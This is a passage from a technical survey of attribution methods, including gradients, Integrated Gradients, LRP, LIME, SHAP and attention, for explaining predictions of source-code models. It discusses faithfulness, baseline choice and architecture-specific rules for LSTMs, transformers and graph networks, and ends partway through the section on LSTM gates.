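# Whether attribution scores show what source-code models use, and how to test them in LSTMs, transformers and graph networks

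## Code models, attribution scores and faithfulness

A source-code model is a neural network that takes all or part of a program and predicts something about it, such as a function's name, whether the function has a security flaw, a sentence describing it, or the code that should come next. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, often many millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it made a particular prediction. Attribution methods try to explain a prediction by giving each part of the input a number, the attribution score, which is meant to measure how much the prediction depended on that part. Tools usually show these scores as a heat map, colored highlighting over the code, which can look convincing even when it misrepresents what the network used.

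### From program text to model input

Neural networks compute on vectors (lists of numbers), so a program must first be converted into vectors. The simplest method is to treat the program as text. A tokenizer splits the source into keywords, names, operators and brackets, and the model learns a vector for each of these tokens. Names are often split further. For example, *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) splits `classTypes` into "class" and "types" and averages their vectors.

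Some systems discard much of the program before it reaches the network. In *VulDeePecker*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) built a detector for C and C++ vulnerabilities that keeps only the lines related to the arguments of a library call. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt that detector in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They cut or padded each snippet to 50 tokens and replaced the programmer's names with placeholders such as `VAR0` and `FUN0`. Such steps limit what attribution scores can show, because tokens removed in preprocessing get no score and a high score on `VAR0` gives no information about the variable's original name.

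The other common input is a code graph, which represents a program as nodes and edges. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual components. An abstract syntax tree shows how the grammar nests the parts of the program, so that an `if` has its condition and its body beneath it. A control-flow graph joins statements in the order in which they can run, and a data-flow graph joins the declaration of a variable to its uses. Detectors often merge several of these into one large graph. Allamanis and colleagues also linked each token to the next one, and each use of a variable to the places where the program last read or wrote it; their graphs averaged 2,228 nodes and 8,350 edges. In such a graph, a single edge can connect two uses of a variable that are a hundred lines apart in the text. The model in *code2vec* (2018) takes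 an intermediate form of input, a collection of paths through the syntax tree from one leaf to another.

### Three architectures

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a sequence one token at a time. It keeps a memory vector, and at each token learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add. Earlier recurrent networks trained poorly on long sequences because the training signal faded as it passed back through the steps. The LSTM's memory reduces this fading. Li and colleagues ran their LSTM over the code in both directions because statements before and after a call can affect its arguments. A final layer turns the resulting vectors into probabilities for "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable".

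A transformer handles all the tokens at once, and each layer recomputes every token's vector as a weighted average over the whole input, using the attention formula $\operatorname{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The product $QK^{T}$ compares each token's query with every token's key, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. CodeBERT, a widely studied transformer for code, is first trained to restore hidden tokens in a large collection of code and comments, then trained further on a particular task. A transformer generates text one token at a time until it produces an end marker (Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati, *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, 2022). Transformers that generate this way are now central to software engineering, according to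 *TokenScope* (2026).

A graph network starts with one vector per node and updates all of them in rounds. In each round, every node sends a message, computed from its current vector, along its edges. Each node then adds up the messages it receives and combines the sum with its own vector. Allamanis and colleagues used eight rounds and found that fewer were not enough for good results. After eight rounds, a node's vector can depend only on nodes up to eight edges away. To make a prediction about a whole function, the network pools the node vectors into one.

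In practice, models mix these designs. GraphCodeBERT is a transformer whose training includes data flow. *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022) uses GREAT, which biases a transformer's attention with the edges of a code graph. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) describes code2seq, which runs a bidirectional LSTM along syntax-tree paths. Models with different architectures therefore often differ in their inputs as well.

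### The tasks

In method naming, the experimenter hides a function's name and the model predicts it from the body. In an example from *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020), code2vec assigns the name "swap" a probability of 95.47% for three lines that exchange two variables. The task is popular partly because the names programmers have already written serve as labels.

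In the variable misuse task, a model picks which of the variables available at some point in a program belongs there. Allamanis and colleagues, who introduced the task, found a real bug of this kind in the open-source database RavenDB. A test fetched an object called `first` but then checked an earlier object, `clazz`, instead of `first`. The code still compiled. Their best model chose the right variable 85.5% of the time.

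Vulnerability detection usually assigns a yes-or-no label to a function or a slice of one. Summarization turns code into a sentence in ordinary language, and generation produces code from a description or from unfinished code. Summarization and generation both output a sequence, so each output token can have its own set of attribution scores.

### What an attribution score looks like

Warnecke and colleagues define the output of an attribution method for an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and a network $N$'s prediction $f_N(x) = y$ as a vector $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_d)$, where $r_i$ is the relevance of $x_i$ to that prediction. A positive $r_i$ counts toward the prediction and a negative one against it. Some methods compute these scores by working backward through the network's calculations, and others by altering the input and measuring how the output changes.

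Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, give a short Java example (comments added here):

```java
void f(int position) {
    List<Obj> mItems = retQueue();     // fetch a list
    if (position > mItems.size())      // position beyond its end?
        return;                        // then stop
    mItems.add(position, genItem());   // insert a new item
    notifyItemInserted(position);      // tell the rest of the program
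    log("Add item;");                  // write to the log
}
```

A graph network for method naming predicted `addItem`, the correct name, with probability 0.743. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up derivatives of the output along a path from an empty input to the real one, gave its five highest scores to these tokens:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| `List` | 0.13 |
| `position` | 0.081 |
| `log` | 0.073 |
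| `mItems` (outside the `add` call) | 0.042 |
| `size` | 0.0092 |

Most programmers would point to `mItems.add`, but no part of that expression is in the table. The network may have predicted the right name from incidental tokens, or the scores may be wrong about what the network used. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. Wang and colleagues also point out that there is no set score below which a token stops mattering.

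In a code graph, the scores attach to nodes. Ganz and colleagues show the graph of a function that reads user input into a 40-character buffer, with each node shaded by its relevance. For prompts to large language models, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues prefer to score larger units, such as one requirement in a task description, because token scores are spread over too many fragments to be much use to a developer (*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, 2025).

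### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use two extreme examples to show that an explanation can have one property without the other. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. People would find an explanation perfectly plausible if it listed the features they say they would use themselves, even though the list had no connection to the model it was supposed to explain.

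A function from Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, makes the difference concrete for code (comments again added):

```c
FFTContext *av_fft_init(int nbits, int inverse) {
    FFTContext *s = av_malloc(sizeof(*s));     // reserve memory
    if (s && ff_fft_init(s, nbits, inverse))   // try to set it up
        av_freep(&s);                          // release the memory
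    return s;
}
```

Rahman and colleagues classify this as a memory leak and trace it to incorrect use of `av_freep`. CodeBERT labeled the function vulnerable with probability 0.9493. When they renamed `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`, which does not change the code's behavior, the probability fell to 0.2270.

A heat map of the original prediction that highlights `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` correctly shows that the prediction depended heavily on those names. A security analyst would still take it for a malfunction, since a variable's name cannot leak memory. The analyst would more readily accept a map that highlights `av_malloc` and `av_freep`. But the verdict flipped after the renaming even though both calls were still there, so a map that attributes the prediction entirely to them is false of this model, however well it describes the bug. Written explanations can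 fail in the same way. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of vulnerability detection, reports language models that gave the correct label with a wrong explanation, and the reverse.

Every heat map also relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. If CodeBERT responded in this example to the combination of a name like `nbits` and a call like `av_freep`, there would be no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

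Researchers broadly agree on the informal definition of faithfulness but not on how to make it precise. Lyu and colleagues found that authors tend to define it by the metric they use, with inconsistent results. Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness unattainable and argued for treating it as a matter of degree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of intervening on the input, within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for such interventions. Under these conditions, testing a model on functions with parts deleted would be valid only if its training had included such functions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

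### True of the model, right about the program, useful to the developer

Discussions of heat maps for code tend to conflate three questions: whether the scores accurately describe the model, whether the model uses the right evidence, and whether the display helps a developer. Each question needs its own kind of test.

Usefulness is the easiest property to separate from the others. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers faulty code completions to repair. The completions had either no highlights, highlights on the tokens the generating model had given the lowest probability, or highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to edit. The low-probability highlights were not attribution scores, but they exactly reflected the model's probabilities, and they helped no more than plain code. The edit highlights made people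 faster, although they were based on which tokens earlier participants had changed in the same completions and so contained no information about the generating model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg had already described the danger of useful but false highlights, using a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system even though every highlight would be false.

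Surveys of users are weak evidence of faithfulness because people who need an explanation of a model cannot tell whether the explanation matches it. Vitale and colleagues asked 37 practitioners to rate their method's explanations for faithfulness and usefulness, and the ratings were favorable. Their other experiment is more informative about the model. They inserted material into prompts, confirmed that the output stayed the same, and found that their method gave the insertions negligible scores.

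Researchers can test whether a model uses the right evidence without a heat map, for example by renaming identifiers, as with `av_fft_init`. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) obscured the names in Python classes, and the score for summaries by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On competitive-programming solutions, where names are already short and uninformative, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), random names lowered language models' recall at recognizing algorithms by only 4 to 5 percentage points and improved their precision. How much a model relies on names evidently varies with the task, so there is no general rule for whether a highlighted name is an error or a discovery.

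A heat map shows what a model uses only if the scores behind it are faithful. Lyu and colleagues observe that when an explanation looks wrong, either the model reasons differently from people or the explanation is unfaithful. A map that looks right may also be unfaithful. Mohammadkhani and colleagues found that CodeBERT's attention weights concentrated on method names and arguments during summarization and on syntax during translation, and concluded that the model was mostly learning what it should. That conclusion holds only if attention weights show what the model uses, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put minimal attention on gendered words while it still relied on them.

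Warnecke and colleagues give an example in which the choice of attribution method changes the diagnosis. Their LSTM detector correctly flagged a seven-line C++ snippet whose last line, a call to `memmove`, copies too much data into a buffer. Integrated Gradients highlighted an earlier call, `wmemset`, which fills the source buffer. For the same prediction, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, highlighted `memmove` and scored `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. An analyst using LIME would conclude that the detector had found the flaw, while one using Integrated Gradients would conclude that it had relied on a nearby call instead.

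## How gradient and relevance scores are computed

Integrated Gradients and LIME can disagree about a line such as the `memmove` call because they compute different quantities. Each attribution method has its own definition of what it means for an output to depend on part of the input, and examples with one or two numbers can show where some of these definitions fail. The formulas below apply to any neural network, but LSTM gates, attention layers and code graphs need extra rules.

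Let $f(x)$ be the output that the method explains. In a vulnerability detector, this could be the probability of "vulnerable" or the logit, which is the raw number that the network converts into a probability. This choice can change how the scores rank the input tokens. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran Integrated Gradients on a language model's answers to 120 questions and compared how the scores ranked the prompt tokens for different choices of $f$. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62 between the logit and the probability. It was 0.47 between the probability and its logarithm, although those two always rise and fall together.

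### Gradients

The plain gradient scores each input number by its derivative,

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, computes these derivatives for all inputs together. The cost is therefore one forward pass and one backward pass, however many tokens the program has.

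A comparison can use `<` or `<=` but nothing in between, so no derivative with respect to a token exists. The method instead differentiates with respect to the token's embedding, the learned vector that represents it in the network. A large gradient means that shifting this vector slightly in some direction would change the output, even if no real token lies in that direction.

Gradients also measure sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a forecast of an investor's capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever the investor puts in. But if $x_1$ is 100,000 and $x_2$ is 1,000, the first investment contributes 105,000 to the forecast and the second only 10,000. Gradient times input gives these contributions:

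$$s_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input takes the same amount of computation as the plain gradient. The result is exact for a linear model. For other models, it extends the slope at $x$ in a straight line back to zero, which can be badly wrong. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs $\operatorname{ReLU}(x - 10)$. ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. At $x = 9.99$ the score is 0. At $x = 10.01$ the output is only 0.01, but the score jumps to 10.01, and the constant in the formula accounts for the other $-10$.

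SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness, the tendency of gradients to fluctuate sharply between nearly identical inputs. It adds random noise $\epsilon_k$ to the input and averages the gradients over $n$ noisy copies:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}.$$

SmoothGrad needs $n$ forward and backward passes, one for each noisy copy of the input. For code graphs, Ganz and colleagues used 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. They tuned these settings on one of their detectors to score well on their own deletion measure, which gave SmoothGrad an advantage on that measure over methods with no settings to tune.

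### From embedding dimensions to one score per token

All of these formulas give one number per embedding dimension, and a heat map needs one per token. If $g_k$ is the gradient for dimension $k$ of a token's embedding and $e_k$ is the embedding's value there, the usual choices are the norm $\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$, the sum $\sum_k g_k$ (or the mean, which ranks tokens identically) and the dot product $\sum_k e_k g_k$. The dot product is gradient times input, added up over the token. The following made-up example has two tokens with two dimensions each:

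| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `memcpy` | (1, 2) | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 | −3 |
| `len` | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

`memcpy` is three times as important as `len` under the norm, irrelevant under the sum because its two large gradients cancel, and evidence against the prediction under the dot product. The norm is never negative, so it can't show that a token counts against the prediction. In a vulnerability detector, the norm could give the same score to a length check that lowers the predicted risk and the unsafe copy that raises it.

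Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, measured how much the choice of aggregation rule matters. They trained classifiers of English text on data in which artificial tokens determined the label, then checked how many of those tokens each method ranked at the top. For BERT, a transformer, plain gradients found 87% to 100% of the tokens with the norm and 34% to 46% with the mean, across nine datasets. For an LSTM, the norm found only about half of them on most of the datasets, and the dot product did better on seven of the nine. A result for "gradients" is therefore hard to interpret without the aggregation rule. Vulnerability studies do not all use the same rule by default. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, chose the dot product for their sequence-based detectors.

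### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighborhood of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

In a model with one input, $x$, the output might rise linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stay at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation. The evidence is already so strong that slightly more or less of it does not change the output. A detector can behave the same way when its predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

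Integrated Gradients avoids the flat spot by averaging gradients over the whole path from a baseline input $\bar{x}$ to the actual input:

$$s_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With $\bar{x} = 0$ and $x = 2$, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the full change in the output.

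Programs approximate the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system. Some evaluations use far fewer. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) used five, with a zero baseline, on Gemma-2b, a small language model. It measured how much of a text a second model had to rewrite, starting from the highest-scored tokens, before Gemma changed its answer. On movie-review sentences, Integrated Gradients needed about as much rewriting as a random ranking (45.7% of tokens against 44.6%), while the plain gradient norm needed 33.5%. The poor result may be partly due to approximating the integral with only five points.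 Using more points does not always help, since Bastings and colleagues saw little improvement from 100 to 1,000.

### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline but skips the path. It runs the network once on each of the two inputs and records every unit's value. On the way back it applies the chain rule of calculus, but at each activation function it replaces the derivative with the average slope between the two recorded values:

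$$\frac{g(z) - g(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}},$$

where $g$ is the activation function, and $z$ and $\bar{z}$ are what enters it for the real input and the baseline. Multiplying the result by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ gives the score. In the saturated example, $1 - x$ falls from 1 to −1 and its ReLU falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is ½ and DeepLIFT also gives $x$ a score of 1. Ancona and colleagues found it a good approximation of Integrated Gradients in most of their tests, at a fraction of the cost, but not for recurrent networks with gates.

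Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Under the epsilon rule, input $i$ receives

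$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_i z_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each. The whole procedure takes one forward and one backward pass.

A ReLU unit with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1 and no bias receives contributions of $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times (-1) = -2$, so it outputs 1. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, LRP splits this output into scores of 3 for the first input and −2 for the second. The first score can be three times the output because the second is negative.

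The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, leaving $z_j$ close to zero. It also absorbs some relevance, as a bias does. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the scores in the example shrink to 2.73 and −1.82, which add up to 0.91. Bach and colleagues also give an alternative that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Ganz and colleagues tried both rules on code graphs and kept the epsilon rule because it gave better results.

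In a network whose only activation function is ReLU, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with this rule is gradient times input with each activation's derivative replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. For ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. In the example above, multiplying the gradients 3 and −1 by the inputs 1 and 2 again gives 3 and −2. The two methods differ for functions such as the sigmoid, which is ½ at zero, so $g(z)/z$ becomes enormous when $z$ is near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores were then concentrated on a few inputs and were not useful.

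LRP consequently inherits the saturation problem in ReLU networks. Sundararajan and colleagues group it with DeepLIFT among the methods that get around flat regions, but in their own one-input example the epsilon rule gives $x$ a score of 0. The ReLU part of the formula is 0 at $x = 2$, so the constant 1 takes all the relevance. The methods compare as follows on the two examples, with a baseline of zero where they need one and a negligible $\varepsilon$:

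| Method | Passes through the network | Saturated input, $x = 2$ | Unit with inputs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 3, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 3, −2 |
| SmoothGrad (noise 0.15) | often 50 of each | about 0 | about 3, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 of each | 1 | 3, −2 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1 | 3, −2 |
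| LRP, epsilon rule | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 3, −2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input, because the chain rule does not hold for average slopes. This is a defect if the scores are meant to describe the function a network computes, but it matters less if they are meant to reflect the steps inside the network, which differ between the two.

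### What completeness guarantees

Integrated Gradients has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}).$$

DeepLIFT satisfies the same equation in networks without multiplying gates. LRP satisfies a version in which the scores add up to the output itself, minus whatever the biases and $\varepsilon$ absorb. Completeness is a good check on the arithmetic. If the scores from Integrated Gradients do not add up, the approximation of the integral probably uses too few steps.

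Completeness restricts only the total of the scores, so it guarantees little else. A method that assigned the entire change in output to the first token of every function would be complete. In the paper that introduced LRP, Bach and colleagues wrote that conservation alone does not make a decomposition unique or guarantee that it is meaningful. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the unit above, this gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1 as required, but the second input gets a positive score even though it reduced the output.

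Sensible attribution methods can all satisfy completeness and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number and limits the output along the entire path from the baseline. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives each input ½. They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Similarly, if a detector reports a flaw only when code contains both an unchecked length and a copy into a buffer, a heat map might highlight one or both, depending on the method.

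Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients by listing several such properties, or axioms, that they claimed only this method satisfies. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, then proves uniqueness within a class of attribution methods from four different sets of axioms. These proofs show that the method follows from the axioms, but not that satisfying the axioms makes a method faithful. Nguyen cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that methods both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at tasks such as spotting a feature that the model should not be using.

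Nguyen's own measurements also suggest that completeness is a poor guide to whether a ranking can be trusted. The language model tested sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the switching between them breaks completeness. Even with 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change was 47%. Yet when Nguyen removed the highest-scored inputs first, the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the output tokens. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22 on two tests.

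Combining the scores for a token's dimensions into one score can also break completeness. A signed sum preserves the total, but a norm does not. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies a method related to Integrated Gradients to language models, ranks tokens by norm and uses a separate signed sum to check the total. A heat map colored by norms therefore doesn't show how the prediction divides among the tokens, even if the underlying method is complete.

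### Choosing a baseline input for code

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain the difference between a model's output for a program and its output for a baseline input, so their scores depend on both inputs. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Source code has no such obvious neutral input, and the meaning of the scores changes with which of the common substitutes is used.

The simplest baseline replaces every embedding with a zero vector. No token has this vector, so the baseline is not a program. Sundararajan and colleagues still recommend it for text, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. They also advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is near zero. Ganz and colleagues followed this approach for code graphs, setting all node features to zero to get a very low prediction score. Their baseline kept the edges of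 the original function's graph, so scores measured from it cannot show how much the graph's shape itself contributed to the prediction.

A low score at the baseline also suits only one of a detector's two labels. Suppose a detector gives a blank input a probability of 0.05 for "vulnerable" and 0.95 for "safe". If it gives a function 0.95 for "vulnerable", the attribution scores add up to the difference from the baseline, 0.90. If it gives another function 0.97 for "safe", they add up to only 0.02. A heat map that stretches its colors over the full range of each function's scores would make both sets look equally strong.

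The other candidates are real tokens. Padding fills short inputs up to a fixed length, so it appears in training, but only after the end of a program and never as a whole program. A mask token appears in the pretraining of models like CodeBERT, but may never appear in fine-tuning for the final task.

A placeholder for an unknown identifier keeps the baseline closest to real code, because it replaces the names and leaves the keywords, operators and calls as they are. But any token that is the same in the input and the baseline scores zero, since $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is zero, so the method divides up only the effect of the names. For the `av_fft_init` function, this baseline would work well for measuring how much of the 0.9493 probability came from `s`, `nbits` and `inverse`, but it couldn't measure the contribution of the `av_freep` call.

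Bastings and colleagues compared three of these baselines on BERT. The table gives the share of texts in which Integrated Gradients, applied to the logit, ranked a single label-determining token first:

| Dataset | Zero vector | Mask | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | 29% | 71% | 79% |
| Long movie reviews | 59% | 99% | 28% |
| Wikipedia comments | 41% | 69% | 36% |

The mask was the safest baseline, while padding was the best on one dataset and the worst on the other two. The zero vector gave the same percentages as gradient times input, which needs only a single step. The choice hardly mattered for the LSTM, where Integrated Gradients found the token at least 99% of the time with every baseline tested. These results come from English texts and one trained copy of each model, so the baselines may well rank differently on code. The size of the differences is more important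 than the ranking, because a poor result for Integrated Gradients on a transformer may be due to the baseline.

Averaging over several baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Integrated Gradients that draws its baselines at random from a chosen distribution. Shrikumar and colleagues used several shuffled copies of each DNA sequence as baselines and averaged the scores. For source code, the baselines could be shuffled copies of a function's tokens or other functions from the training data, but someone still has to decide which programs count as neutral.

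### Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and attention

Four other kinds of score appear regularly in experiments as rivals to gradients and LRP. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with a neutral value and records how much the output falls:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } x_i).$$

Occlusion scores are easy to interpret because each one measures the effect of an actual change to the input. The method needs an extra forward pass for every token, and the scores do not generally add up to the output. For the unit with inputs 1 and 2, setting only the first to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, and setting only the second to zero raises it from 1 to 3. The scores are therefore 1 and −2, which sum to −1 rather than to the output of 1.

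Occlusion also misses evidence that the program contains twice. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output reaches its maximum once its two inputs add up to 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one does not change the output, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. The gradient is also 0 for both, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give each input ½. A function with two unsafe calls, either of which is enough for the model's verdict, would produce the same pattern of scores.

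LIME and KernelSHAP, the most common form of SHAP, remove random groups of tokens instead. Both create many altered copies of the input and describe each one by a list $z$ of ones and zeros that records which tokens remain. They then look for the token scores $\phi$ that best predict the model's outputs:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big[f(z) - \phi \cdot z\big]^2.$$

LIME and SHAP differ mainly in the weights $\pi(z)$. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, while SHAP sets the weights so that $\phi$ approximates Shapley values. A token's Shapley value is the change in the output when that token is added to the input, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added. A snippet of 50 tokens has about $3 \times 10^{64}$ such orders, so in practice SHAP has to rely on samples.

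Neither method needs access to the network's internals, but both are slow, and their scores vary with the number of copies and the replacement token. Bastings and colleagues tested LIME on BERT using long reviews in which the order of two tokens determined the label. LIME found 44% of those tokens with 100 copies, 70% with 1,000 and 71% with 3,000. Replacing tokens with the unknown-word token mostly worked better than using the mask token.

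Attention weights, the shares that tokens have in a transformer's averages, take the least computation to obtain because the model already calculates them. To get one score per token, the user has to select or combine the weights of many layers. *GlobEnc* (2022) reports that scores combined across layers agree better with gradients than scores from any single layer, but the gradients may themselves be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. In an LSTM with attention, an input token can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state, and attention weights leave out both routes.

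## How LSTMs, transformers and graph networks change the calculation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a natural rule for sums, because each input contributes a definite share of the total. LSTMs and transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and a product has no such shares. When a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, for example, no particular part of the resulting 2 comes from either number. Graph networks are difficult because each node's vector soon contains information from many other nodes. Researchers have written special rules for each architecture, so "LRP" can mean different calculations in different papers.

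### Gates and fading gradients in LSTMs

At each token $t$, an LSTM updates its memory $c_t$ and its output $y_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The new content $z_t$, the forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ all depend on the current token and the previous output. Every entry of a gate lies between 0 and 1.

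A gradient that travels back along the memory shrinks by the factor $f_t$ at every step. With a forget gate of 0.9, about 12% of it remains after 20 tokens and 0.5% after 50. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a similar decay and tested for it in trained networks. Their inputs were 100 time steps of random noise, and the label depended on whether a block of ones was added or subtracted at a known position. When the block filled steps 30 to 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the inputs correctly, but the overlap between its gradient scores and the input was zero. When the block came at the end, the overlap rose to 0.019. The overlap was also zero for a block at the start, but there the model was right only 53.4% of the time, so it was making little use of the block.

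The middle block is the informative case because the model clearly used it. But the overlap measure falls when all the scores are small, regardless of which steps score highest, so the zero overlap does not prove that the wrong steps scored highest.

Relevance propagation fades in the same way. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, derived the relevance of a token $k$ steps before the end, for a simplified LSTM in which new content depends only on the current token:

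$$R_{t-k} \propto \Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} f_{t-j}\Big)\, i_{t-k}\, z_{t-k}.$$

The product of forget gates that makes an early token's score fade also determines how much of that token's contribution is still in the memory at the end. A low score therefore correctly shows that little of the contribution remains.

### A rule that gives gates no relevance

The formula above already relies on a decision about products. When a gate $g$ multiplies a signal $s$ to give $p$, the rule now standard for LSTMs passes all the relevance to the signal:

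$$(R_g, R_s) = (0, R_p).$$

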